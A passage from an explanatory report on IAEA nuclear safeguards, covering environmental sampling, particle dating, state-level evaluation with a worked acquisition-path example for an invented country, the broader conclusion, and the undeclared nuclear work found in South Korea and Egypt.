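If a government says it separated plutonium only once, three years ago, a group of particles with an americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio near 0.05 would contradict it, because someone must have purified that plutonium about a year ago. Inspectors learned from this kind of evidence in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium in several campaigns. The method assumes that the separation removed all the americium and that the sample comes from one batch. A mixture of old and new plutonium would give an age in between, which is a good reason to date particles individually.

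That is difficult because a particle one micrometre across contains only a few picograms (trillionths of a gram) of plutonium, and the americium in it may weigh a thousandth as much. The two isotopes also have nearly the same mass, so a mass spectrometer cannot easily tell them apart. Miyamoto and colleagues solved this in 2013 by dissolving each particle, adding a tracer of americium-243 and separating the two elements chemically before counting. They tested eight particles from a reference material purified 3.9 years earlier. The measured ages were off by 7 to 105 days, with an average error of 41 days. Earlier measurements of similar accuracy had used about a thousand times as much plutonium. The method can be more accurate with a larger and older sample. Fitzgerald and Inn, in *How Old Is It?*, dated a 38-year-old reference material to within two weeks.

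Uranium particles are much harder to date than plutonium particles. A one-micrometre particle of weapon-grade uranium gains only a few hundred atoms a year of thorium-230, the decay product analysts would look for. A plutonium particle of the same size gains more than two million atoms of americium-241 a year if half a percent of it is plutonium-241.

Other isotope ratios can date material from hot cells that have held spent fuel. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days and caesium-137 one of 30 years, so the ratio of cerium-144 to caesium-137 falls by more than half each year. If a cell has been idle for a decade, as its operator says, its dust should contain almost no cerium-144.

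### The field trials and the Board's decision

Sampling's success in Iraq did not prove that it would work as a routine measure, because inspectors there could go almost anywhere and the ruined plants had spread contamination widely. Germany told the Board in 1993 that it doubted the methods were reliable.

The trials under Programme 93+2 ran from September 1993 to March 1995. Teams sampled at and around enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and research centres whose work they already knew, including the old K-25 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They checked whether the laboratory results matched the declared work. The United States spent $6–8 million on the programme over three years, and a US Air Force centre did most of the particle analysis.

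In most cases the samples confirmed what the host had declared. Particle analysis of swipes taken inside a site gave the clearest evidence of current and past work. Water, soil and vegetation sometimes contained identifiable traces several kilometres from a facility, depending on its type and size. When analysts compared bulk and particle analysis on particle-rich samples, the results were about the same, which suggested that the cheaper bulk analysis would be enough at many sites.

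The trials were good evidence that the laboratories could recognise nuclear work from its dust, but weaker evidence that sampling would catch cheating, since the hosts had volunteered and the teams knew what each plant did. Outsiders also had trouble judging the results, because each host country had to approve their release. China complained in December 1994 that significant questions about the trials were still open.

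Companies also worried that sensitive sampling might find harmless traces outside a plant whose operator claimed it emitted nothing, which could alarm the public or complicate the plant's licence. Particles could reveal commercial secrets too, such as how an enrichment plant operated.

The June 1995 decision on Part 1 allowed sampling only where inspectors already had access, which made it easier for governments to accept. Inspectors started in 1996 with enrichment plants and hot cells, where they wanted to rule out undeclared high enrichment and undeclared reprocessing. At each plant they took a first set of swipes to record the traces left by past work. They could then check later samples against this baseline for changes.

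Hooper reported in the IAEA Bulletin that by October 1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at nine enrichment plants in five countries and 39 hot-cell complexes in 26 countries. Kuhn and Fischer, in *Environmental Sampling Information*, put the total at 81 facilities by the end of 1999. The IAEA has since collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, and its laboratories analyse over 400 a year on average.

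If a result does not match a plant's declared work, according to Cooley and colleagues, the agency's analysts first have the sample measured again, take new samples and ask the operator for an explanation. They then discuss a written evaluation with the state and may revise it if the state supplies new information.

### What a swipe cannot settle

A particle is evidence of what happened to the uranium or plutonium in it, but not of where this happened or who did it. Second-hand machines carry dust from wherever they ran before, which is how Iran explained the highly enriched uranium that inspectors found on its centrifuge equipment. Analysts can test such a claim properly only if they have samples or records from the earlier owner. Visitors can also bring particles, as the American scientist did in Iraq. Small amounts of plutonium may be fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, which ended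 in 1980.

A swipe may not show when particles were produced. Highly enriched uranium in a plant that should make only reactor fuel is strong evidence that the plant once made material it did not declare, unless someone brought the particles in. But the plant could have made it last month or before the state signed its safeguards agreement. A baseline helps because inspectors can look for particles that were not there before, although old dust can also move to a new place.

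A state can also reduce the traces by fitting fine filters, storing liquid waste on site and trapping some of the gases. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that a small, well-built enrichment plant making enough material for one or two bombs a year could be quite difficult to detect from its emissions. It also suggests that a government might deliberately scatter contamination to confuse inspectors, though this could prompt a much larger search. Demolition may not remove every trace. Syria cleared and rebuilt a bombed site before inspectors arrived, and they still found uranium particles, though Syria said the particles came from the bombs.

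Some work, such as spinning empty centrifuges or building a reprocessing plant that has not yet handled fuel, leaves no nuclear trace. A clean sample from such a site is accurate but offers little reassurance.

The greatest limit of environmental sampling is that inspectors have to know where to swipe. IAEA officials believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed Iraq's secret work, and they were probably right about the experiments at Tuwaitha. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that Iraq might have moved this work elsewhere if it had known that inspectors took samples. Separate sites would have cost more and needed their own staff and services, which might have made them easier for other governments to notice.

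### Sampling over wide areas

Article 9 of the Additional Protocol was meant to help with remote sites. It provides for "wide-area environmental sampling", in which inspectors collect samples at a set of places across a region to look for signs of a plant at an unknown location.

Rivers are the easiest place to start sampling because rain washes particles into them, their sediment keeps a record of past releases, and inspectors can follow a suspicious trace upstream. In the mid-1990s the IAEA sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations in Iraq every two years.

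American scientists estimated what a small reprocessing plant with good emission controls would release while producing 8 kg of plutonium a year, one significant quantity. They scaled down the 1991 releases from Sellafield, a large British plant. By their estimate, the small plant would release about 125 grams of iodine-129 into water, if the fuel was old, and 15 grams of technetium-99. If the iodine mixed evenly into a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second, each litre would contain more than 100 billion atoms of it. The most sensitive spectrometers of the time could detect one atom of a rare isotope among 10¹⁵ others. But the operator of a small secret plant could store its liquid waste instead of releasing it, and in a dry country rain might be too scarce to wash particles from the air into a river.

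Some traces, including krypton, which is hard to trap, can travel hundreds of kilometres through the air. But a reprocessing plant releases its gases in short puffs, when workers cut up and dissolve a batch of fuel, and a puff may pass between two sampling stations. Inspectors would need many stations, frequent visits over a long period, and weather models to work out where a trace came from. A centrifuge plant would be even harder to find this way because it does not release these gases.

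The Office of Technology Assessment judged that air monitoring on this scale would be "very expensive" but gave no total. A hypothetical country of 400,000 square kilometres, a little smaller than Iraq, would need 160 stations at one per 2,500 square kilometres. If staff changed each filter once a week, laboratories would receive 8,320 filters a year, about 20 times the number of samples they now analyse for the whole world. In 1995 the most accurate mass spectrometry in common use cost several thousand dollars a sample. At $3,000 a sample, analysis would cost about $25 million a year, excluding the cost of the stations. Cheaper screening could reduce this considerably, but even with weekly filter changes, a short release might be indistinguishable from the background.

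Mexico and China opposed wide-area sampling in 1996. Mexico wanted proof that it worked and saved money, while China also raised concerns about security and confidentiality. European governments objected that in a region of small countries, shared rivers and many legal nuclear plants, a trace found in one country might well come from a neighbour.

Germany proposed the compromise that became Article 9. The agency may not ask for access until the Board has approved the technique and detailed procedures for using it, and the agency must then consult the state. A state that cannot open a chosen location must make every reasonable effort to offer another. Belgium, Spain and Germany wanted the text to require proof of feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The United States objected and the committee left these conditions out, but Rosenthal and colleagues expect the Board to consider them anyway.

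Article 9 remains unused because the Board has not approved its use. The cost and uncertain results are probably enough to explain this, but the agency also has a cheaper alternative. If a satellite image or a tip from another government raises a question about a place, inspectors can ask to take samples there under Article 5.

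## Evaluating a state as a whole, from the 1990s to today

A dust sample, satellite image or export report rarely proves much alone. Since the mid-1990s, IAEA analysts have combined everything the agency knows about a country in one continuing review, called state evaluation, and looked for inconsistencies. They produced the first evaluation report on a state in 1995.

The IAEA now has a separate evaluation group for each state with a safeguards agreement, drawn from its Department of Safeguards and led by a "country officer". The group reviews incoming information, plans the year's inspections and writes an annual report on the state. The fullest descriptions are in two IAEA papers for the Board, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) and *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).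 The Secretariat wrote both for governments that wanted to know how it was using these reviews.

### Comparing what the agency knows

Most of the information comes from the states themselves. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 lines of nuclear material accounts a year, 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, and 150 reports of purchase enquiries that suppliers had refused. Inspectors add measurements, samples and camera footage, and analysts add trade statistics, scientific papers, company websites, news and satellite images.

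Analysts then compare these sources. If one country reports shipping uranium, the buyer's accounts should show it arriving. If a laboratory declares joint research with a foreign partner, the partner's government should have declared it too. Analysts also check a state's reported depleted uranium against an IAEA directory of radiotherapy centres, because some hospital machines use the metal as shielding.

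Satellite images help the agency check the site maps that states submit under the Additional Protocol. If an image shows a building missing from the map, the agency asks the state about it. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Some come from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Images are good at showing new construction, fences and power lines, but not what people are doing inside a building, so a picture of Tarmiya in 1990 would not have revealed what the main building was for.

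### Knowing what to look for

To recognise an outdated process like the one at Tarmiya, analysts need to know its signs, which the IAEA sets out in its "physical model". The model grew out of Programme 93+2 work on charting the routes to weapons-usable material. The agency's safeguards glossary describes it as an overview of every known process for turning uranium ore into such material, with the equipment and materials each process needs. It covers old methods as well as modern ones.

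For each process, the model lists indicators, which are signs that someone may be carrying it out or preparing to. An indicator is strong if it would hardly ever appear without the process, and weak if it has many other explanations. Rotor tubes made for gas centrifuges would be a strong indicator of enrichment, while a purchase of hydrofluoric acid would be a weak one because many industries use it. Several weak indicators together can still justify a question. If the firm that bought the acid also ordered corrosion-resistant valves, and a chemist in the same town published a paper on uranium fluorides, an analyst would want to know what the firm was making.

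The department set up a unit to collect open-source information in 1991. By 2014 it subscribed to large commercial databases of news and scientific papers and had contracts with about 20 suppliers of satellite images. Searches return more than anyone could read, so software now collects items automatically and helps analysts decide which to read first. An analyst checks each item before it counts as relevant. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports progress in using machine learning for this work.

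Ranking articles by the indicators they mention saves a lot of reading, but it favours activities that already look nuclear. A simple ranking might give an article three points for each strong indicator, two for each medium one and one for each weak one. An article about uranium gas and centrifuge rotors would rank at the top. A foundry's notice about an order for large iron castings would score nothing, although such castings became the magnets in Iraq's separators.

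### Information from other governments

"Third-party information" is the agency's term for anything that a government, organisation or individual volunteers about another state, including refused export orders and intelligence. Under the practice the Secretariat described in 2014, technical staff assess whether the information is credible, compare it with what the agency already knows, and raise any concern with the state itself first. Only staff who need the information for their work may see it. The Secretariat also keeps the Board informed about how it uses the information.

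According to the IAEA, some of this material had turned out to be accurate and some had not been credible. The Secretariat stressed that it was a very small part of the agency's information. That is true by volume, but volume is a poor measure of influence. A single tip can lead inspectors to a hidden plant, as happened repeatedly in Iraq in 1991, even when hundreds of thousands of accounting entries have not revealed it.

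These checks protect a state against careless use of a false report, but less well against a good forgery, because the practice described in 2014 does not require the IAEA to show the state the original evidence or name the government that supplied it. An accused government may therefore have to answer a claim it cannot examine. But full disclosure would probably lead intelligence services to stop sharing information that could expose their sources.

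### From the annual report to the Board

The evaluation group's annual report goes first to the director of the relevant inspection division, then to a departmental committee. Each year the head of safeguards also appoints separate teams to review a sample of the evaluations. The committee recommends conclusions to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states together to the Board. The agency then publishes a summary, but not the individual evaluations.

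Outsiders therefore see the conclusion about a country without the reasoning behind it. Some of this secrecy is necessary because the files contain commercial secrets and intelligence. But other governments have to judge the quality of an evaluation mostly by the procedures that produced it.

### Planning for an invented state

The group uses the same knowledge to plan inspections. In acquisition path analysis, it lists the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material for a bomb, estimates how long each would take and decides which steps inspectors should try to detect. The group makes no assumption about whether the state wants a bomb. The analysis ends once the state has suitable material, so it does not cover designing and building the weapon.

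Taravia, an invented country, has a mine that produces 200 tonnes of uranium a year, a 10-megawatt research reactor that runs on imported natural uranium fuel, and a pond holding spent fuel that contains 12 kg of plutonium. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol are in force.

**Listing the paths.** Taravia could separate plutonium from its existing spent fuel, or secretly make more fuel and irradiate it in the reactor, as Iraq did on a small scale. It could also build a secret enrichment plant or a secret reactor and supply either with uranium from the mine.

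Since 2024 the agency has used a standard procedure to estimate how long a path would take in states with an Additional Protocol and a clean overall finding. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant, with fixed times for processing one significant quantity of material. Analysts consider whether the state has the industry, equipment and knowledge to build such a plant. They class a path as near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if two to five years, and long-term if longer.

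For the second path, the slowest part is irradiation. As a rule of thumb, a natural uranium reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. If it runs 300 days a year and secret fuel fills the whole core, Taravia gets

10 × 300 × 1 g = 3,000 g, or 3 kg a year

One significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so irradiation would take about 2.7 years. If building a fuel workshop takes a year and reprocessing takes a few months, the total is about four years. The other times in the table are invented.

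| Path | Steps | Time | Class | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remove spent fuel from the pond; separate the plutonium in a secret plant | 1.5 years | Near-term | 90% |
| B | Divert uranium and make fuel secretly; irradiate it in the declared reactor; separate the plutonium secretly | 4 years | Medium-term | 50% |
| C | Divert uranium from the mine; convert and enrich it in secret plants | 6 years | Long-term | 20% |
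| D | Divert uranium from the mine; build a secret reactor and reprocessing plant | 8 years | Long-term | 20% |

The agency sets higher detection goals for short paths and for those that use the most sensitive materials or processes. Its current figures are internal, so the last column uses the 90%, 50% and 20% levels it has long used for checking declared material.

**Turning goals into objectives.** Path A has two steps that inspectors might detect. Suppose the group thinks it has only a 0.2 chance of noticing a secret reprocessing plant. If p is the chance of noticing that fuel has left the pond, then

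1 − (1 − p) × (1 − 0.2) ≥ 0.9, so p ≥ 0.875

Most of the effort therefore goes to the pond. Cameras can watch it between visits, and inspectors can count the fuel elements and look for the faint blue glow that spent fuel, unlike a dummy, gives off in water. The agency has recently approved a partly autonomous robot for this check.

**Choosing inspections.** The plan for Taravia might then include:

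- one full stocktaking at the reactor and four visits on random dates, partly to see what is in the core
- a complementary access visit to the mine, to compare its equipment and stores with the declared output
- swipes from shielded cells at the university, where chemists could practise reprocessing
- regular satellite images of the mine and reactor, and a search of trade data for chemical plant equipment
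- a periodic review of whether Taravia has gained the skills to build centrifuges.

The last three matter most for paths C and D, where there is little declared activity to inspect. Accountancy at the mine would not help much, because one significant quantity of enriched uranium would take about six tonnes of natural uranium, or 3% of the mine's yearly output, and the Additional Protocol does not require the mine to measure its production to accounting standards.

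The analysis depends heavily on the time estimates. If path A took 26 months instead of 18, it would drop into the medium-term class and might receive less attention. Path C could be much shorter than six years if Taravia bought complete centrifuges from a smuggler. Standard times make the analysis more consistent from one country to another, but they can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Combining weak checks

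Path B shows how several weak checks can add up. Suppose the group has a 0.3 chance of detecting the secret fuel workshop, a 0.4 chance of detecting misuse of the reactor and the same 0.2 chance of detecting secret reprocessing. If the three checks are independent, Taravia escapes only when all of them fail:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336

The chance that at least one check succeeds is 1 − 0.336 = 0.664, or about 66%, which meets the 50% goal even though no single check does.

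The result depends heavily on independence. The checks might all rely on the same satellite images, the same team's assumptions or the same official's account of how the reactor operates. Imagine that Taravia has an even chance of finding a method of concealment that defeats all three at once, perhaps a well-guarded military base that nobody suspects. To keep the same averages of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the checks must work twice as well in the other half of cases, with chances of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The overall chance of detection is then

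0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.476

This misses the goal, although each check is as good on average as before. If the weaker checks detected only what the strongest one would also detect, the overall figure would fall to 0.4. Adding a different kind of evidence can therefore help more than another visit of the same kind.

### The broader conclusion

For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To do so, the agency must have done enough checking, resolved the questions that arose, and found no indication that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. The Secretariat drew the first such conclusion in 1999 and reconsiders each one every year.

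If the evaluation is still going on, the agency concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. It draws the same conclusion for states without a protocol, because it lacks the access and information to give assurance about anything undeclared. The agency's statements in the 1980s did not distinguish between declared and undeclared material.

The table shows the position for 2024, using figures from the IAEA and JAEA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

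| Group of states | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| States using an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
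| States outside the NPT with agreements on particular items | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected plants remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

A small quantities protocol suspends most reporting and inspection for a state with little or no nuclear material. The Board tightened the standard text in 2005, but some states kept the old version, which lets them withhold even an initial report. The agency has stopped drawing any conclusion about those states.

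The IAEA again drew 75 broader conclusions for 2025, with 63 evaluations continuing, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Ukraine was not among the 75 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, although they found nothing suspicious. A state can therefore lose the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong.

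### Fewer routine inspections

A state with the broader conclusion can receive fewer routine inspections, under arrangements called integrated safeguards. This follows the experts' 1993 advice that the agency can visit spent fuel less often if it has found no sign of a secret reprocessing plant. Australia was the first state to come under integrated safeguards, in 2001. By 2024 they applied in 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion.

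Random timing makes up for some of the lost visits. At certain plants, the operator sends the agency a time-stamped record of each day's work through an electronic "mailbox" and cannot change it afterwards. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the record with what they see. If they make four visits in randomly chosen weeks of a 50-week year, and cheating would be visible for ten of those weeks, the chance that at least one visit falls in a bad week is

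1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.60

Twelve visits on fixed dates might do worse, because the operator could tidy up before each one.

For these states the agency also does not have to pursue every objective on every path each year. This saves effort, but if the broader conclusion is wrong, the agency will inspect less often in a country that is hiding something. Random visits and the yearly re-evaluation reduce this risk but do not remove it, because both become less informative as the agency collects less new evidence.

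### Workload and savings

The IAEA inspectorate has a large workload. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running. Inspectors can now use image-recognition software to review footage at seven Canadian plants, and the IAEA reports that this has substantially reduced review time.

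The Secretariat's best published evidence of savings compares how much nuclear material different groups of states had in 2014 with how much of the safeguards budget the agency spent on each group.

| Group of states in 2014 | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 with a protocol but no broader conclusion | 2% | About 8% |
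| 55 with a comprehensive agreement only | 2% | More than 20% |

The first group cost far less per tonne of material, but integrated safeguards explain only part of the difference. The first group included Japan, Canada and Germany, whose large plants hold a lot of material in a few places. The last group included Iran, where inspectors were unusually busy in 2014. Comparing the same countries before and after the change would provide better evidence.

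The 2024 procedure offers something closer to that, but it seems to reduce field visits only modestly. By mid-2025 the agency had applied it or its earlier version to 45 states. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The effect on the total was "very limited", though inspectors shifted their attention within countries.

Funding could matter more than any of this. The United States and China together supply 45% of the IAEA's annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

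### The state-level concept

The Secretariat plans safeguards by considering a country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole, an approach it calls the "state-level concept". It first used the term with the Board in its safeguards report for 2004. Before then, detailed criteria from the late 1980s had largely determined what inspectors did at each type of plant. The criteria were based on the assumption that any state might already have everything else it needed to make a bomb, so inspectors treated similar plants alike in every country.

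Under the new approach, six "state-specific factors" can change the plan:

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
2. the state's nuclear plants, materials and related technical abilities
3. the technical quality of the national or regional office that keeps the nuclear accounts
4. whether the agency can use measures such as remote monitoring or unannounced visits there
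5. how far the state and the agency cooperate, for instance on reports, visas and access
6. the agency's practical experience in the country, from unresolved questions to power cuts that disable cameras.

The first four are fairly easy to check, but the fifth and sixth leave more room for judgement. An official can count late reports, but has to decide whether a slow answer about an odd sample was evasive.

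The concept attracted less attention while the agency applied it only to countries with the broader conclusion. Around 2010 the Secretariat planned to extend it to all states with comprehensive agreements, and in September 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation. Russia and other critics feared that officials would judge countries subjectively and reward those they trusted, and that hostile governments would use intelligence to steer inspections.

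These objections were serious because equal treatment had helped persuade many states to accept safeguards, and a uniform rule is easy for everyone to verify. But uniform rules let a state work out what inspectors would not do, and they took little account of a country's ability to build a secret plant. A reactor arguably needs closer attention in a country that could build a reprocessing plant in a year than in one that would need a decade.

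In its first reply, in August 2013, the Secretariat said it assessed the factors objectively, did not use them to grade states and excluded political considerations. It also said accountancy would remain the main basis for conclusions about declared material. Many governments still had questions, so officials held six technical meetings in 2014 and produced a much longer paper.

The 2014 paper made several assurances more specific. It called the list of six factors "exhaustive" and said the agency would consult each state about those likely to affect inspections. It also said that the concept created no new rights or obligations and could not give the agency the powers of an Additional Protocol in a country without one. The 2013 paper had listed detecting undeclared activities first among the agency's aims. The 2014 paper instead listed detecting diversion of declared material first, and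 noted that the order did not indicate importance.

The Secretariat conceded little on intelligence. It described its checks and noted that third-party information was a small share of what it used, but it kept the right to use it. Giving up that right would have meant abandoning one of the main lessons of Iraq, but keeping it left the critics' concern about fabricated evidence unresolved.

The agency's later work suggests that the critics' concern about subjectivity had some basis. In 2018 the Secretariat reviewed its experience with state-level plans, and in 2019 it started a project to make them more consistent. That project produced the standard times, detection goals and software used in the 2024 procedure. The Secretariat now describes the results as "reproducible", which implies that two groups might previously have produced different plans for the same country. Russian experts were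 among those who helped define the model secret plant.

The Secretariat says the new procedure allows the agency "to differentiate between States without discrimination". This seems reasonable as a description of the method, since the same technical facts should now lead to the same goals. Outsiders cannot easily test the claim, however, because the goals and plans are confidential. So far the procedure covers only states with the broader conclusion. The Secretariat is still adapting it for countries without a protocol, where disputes over fairness are likely to be sharper.

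By 2025 the Secretariat had explained the procedure informally to 25 Board members and other interested states. In June 2026 the European Union told the Board that it supported the concept and wanted more information as it developed. *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) supports the agency's efforts to make safeguards more efficient, including the responsible use of AI.

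Agreement in the wider membership is fragile. Russia's mission in Vienna said that the General Conference of September 2026 adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости in *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The conference did adopt an Egyptian resolution on safeguards in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). The two reports do not make clear whether the yearly resolution on strengthening safeguards was among the five.

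### What finding nothing is worth

The broader conclusion rests on the IAEA having found no signs of diverted nuclear material or undeclared nuclear activities. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the agency was to find signs if either existed.

Suppose that 5% of countries like Taravia have a hidden programme, and that honest countries never cause a false alarm. If the agency would detect 66.4% of programmes in a year, the chance that a country with a clean result is hiding one is

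(0.05 × 0.336) / (0.05 × 0.336 + 0.95) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

The next table applies the same formula to other assumptions.

| Ability to detect a programme | Chance one exists after one clean year | After five clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 66%, independent each year | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 48%, with half of programmes in a permanent blind spot | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 10%, independent each year | 4.5% | 3.0% |

In the first row, each clean year adds a lot of confidence. In the second, the first clean year rules out nearly all the programmes the agency can detect, so later years add almost nothing. Iraq had a long record of clean inspections before 1991, but nearly all of them checked the same few places.

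The agency can justify the broader conclusion only as strongly as it can show that its methods would detect hidden work. For declared material, statisticians can calculate the chance that inspectors will notice a given loss. For undeclared plants, there are too few known cases to measure success rates, so figures such as 0.3 and 0.2 in a plan are largely expert judgement. The IAEA acknowledged part of this in 2014, when it said it would specify the effort needed to find undeclared activities "in more general terms". The newer procedure also sets targets for these steps, but that does not show that analysts can meet them.

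In its quality checks, the agency mostly looks at whether an evaluation group did the planned work and followed the method. It could test the groups more directly by planting invented weapons programmes in realistic country files and counting how many they found. Even that test would cover only the kinds of concealment its designers could imagine.

The agency's wording is also stronger than its evidence. The Secretariat finds "no indication" of undeclared material that in its judgement would raise a concern. From this it concludes that all material "remained in peaceful activities", which sounds like a fact about the whole country. The 2014 paper states that absolute assurance is impossible, but the one-line conclusion that governments quote omits that warning.

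## What the reformed system caught and missed outside Iran

One rough test of the reformed system is to imagine Iraq under the new rules. Another is to look at countries since found to have done undeclared nuclear work.

### Iraq under an Additional Protocol

Suppose that Iraq had brought an Additional Protocol into force in 1988 but lied in its declarations, and that the IAEA already had today's laboratories, satellite images and analysts.

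| Part of the programme | What would have applied | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and plutonium experiments at Tuwaitha | Access to every building on a nuclear site, with swipes | Inspectors expose it |
| Uranium recovery at Al Qaim | Declaration of ore plants, with access | Inspectors find the plant, but Iraq could understate its output |
| Al Jesira conversion plant and Tarmiya separation plant | Access anywhere to resolve a question | Needs a tip; swipes could then settle it |
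| Centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya and factory at Al Furat | Declaration of state research and of centrifuge manufacturing | Needs a tip, because smugglers do not report their exports |
| Unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat | Early design information; access anywhere | Needs a tip, and clean swipes leave its purpose open |
| Magnet workshops | Declaration of separator manufacturing, but not of ordinary castings | Could stay hidden |
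| Weapon design at Al Atheer | Nothing that clearly covers it | Could stay hidden |
| 1990 plan to seize safeguarded reactor fuel | Cameras and fuel counts under the older agreement | Inspectors notice at the next check, perhaps too late |

The clearest gain is at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have entered the buildings they used to walk past and collected uranium dust on swipes. According to DFAT, the first sign that Iraq had enriched uranium came from particles on the clothes of hostages it had held. A similar particle from Tuwaitha would have raised questions about where the uranium came from and who had worked on it, and the answers might have led inspectors to Al Jesira and Tarmiya. But Iraq would have known about the swipes and could have kept such work away from Tuwaitha.

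For the remote sites, the main change is that the agency would have needed less evidence to ask for access. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, but a suspicion was too little for a special inspection. Under a protocol, it could have been enough for the agency to raise a question and then ask for access at a day's notice, but only if the government had shared it. Iraq could not have kept inspectors out by calling Tarmiya an army base, because both the older agreement and the protocol allow access to military sites, as Kerr and Nikitin told the US Congress in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (2017).

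### South Korea: two particles and a declaration

South Korea's undeclared work resembled Iraq's at Tuwaitha, though on a tiny scale. Scientists did it inside a national research institute that inspectors already visited. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reconstructs what happened.

In April and May 1982, scientists in Seoul dissolved a small fuel assembly that they had irradiated in a research reactor, and tried to separate its roughly 0.7 grams of plutonium. South Korea estimated that less than 40 milligrams had ended up in the solution, about one part in 200,000 of a significant quantity. Its stock list for 31 May still placed the assembly in the reactor core. A later report wrote it off as discarded, unirradiated fuel, so an auditor reading the accounts would have seen nothing wrong.

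In November 1997, 15 years after the experiment, the agency found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with traces of plutonium on swipes from the reactor's hot cells. The particles matched nothing South Korea had declared, and inspectors had found them without an Additional Protocol. Routine swiping of hot cells was new and the agency treated the result with caution, so it waited until December 1999 to raise the matter. South Korea admitted nothing. Another set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea explained the experiment on 31 March 2004, more than six years after the agency found the particles.

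The laser enrichment case went differently. In December 2002 and again in April 2003, the agency asked to visit the institute's laser centre in Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect on 19 February 2004. Inspectors got into the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. It still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

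The declaration arrived on 23 August and contradicted this. In 2000, scientists had used lasers to produce 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of 10.2% and a peak of 77%. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004. About 14 scientists had taken part, with the approval of the institute's president.

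South Korea made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, and the agency learned of some of this conversion work only through its own checks. A question based on published sources also led South Korea to declare a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–81, which had raised the uranium-235 content to just 0.72%.

South Korea confessed under the protocol, rather than being caught by inspectors. Its officials had to sign a description of the country's nuclear research, knowing that inspectors had twice asked about that laboratory and would soon be able to take swipe samples there. This probably gave them a strong reason to question their own scientists, though the plutonium finding may have done as much to persuade them that concealment was pointless.

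The Board closed its discussion in November 2004 without reporting South Korea to the Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* argues that South Korea and Egypt were effectively cases of non-compliance and that the Board's response caused confusion about what the term means. The criticism is fair under the rules, since South Korea had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material. But a mild response is also useful, because governments have less reason to declare old experiments if they expect to be punished for them.

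### Egypt: published papers

Egypt had no Additional Protocol in 2004, when IAEA analysts noticed that current and former staff of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority had published papers on uranium work that Egypt had not reported. The agency raised this with Egypt, which cooperated.

In February 2005 the Director General reported that Egypt had failed to disclose nuclear facilities, material and experiments. He called this "a matter of concern", according to the Arms Control Association. But he had no indication of a weapons programme, and the inspectors' findings so far were consistent with Egypt's account.

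That account turned out to be incomplete. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) cites a later safeguards report in which the agency said Egypt had handed over more unreported material between 2004 and 2006. After October 2006 Egypt searched the whole country and found still more, including items made of depleted uranium. Carnegie considers this a clear breach that the agency should have reported to the Board by May 2007. Forgotten stores plausibly explain much of the material, but Egyptian officials seem not to have known what their country held, which limits what inspectors could have learned by asking them.

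### Libya: spies and smugglers

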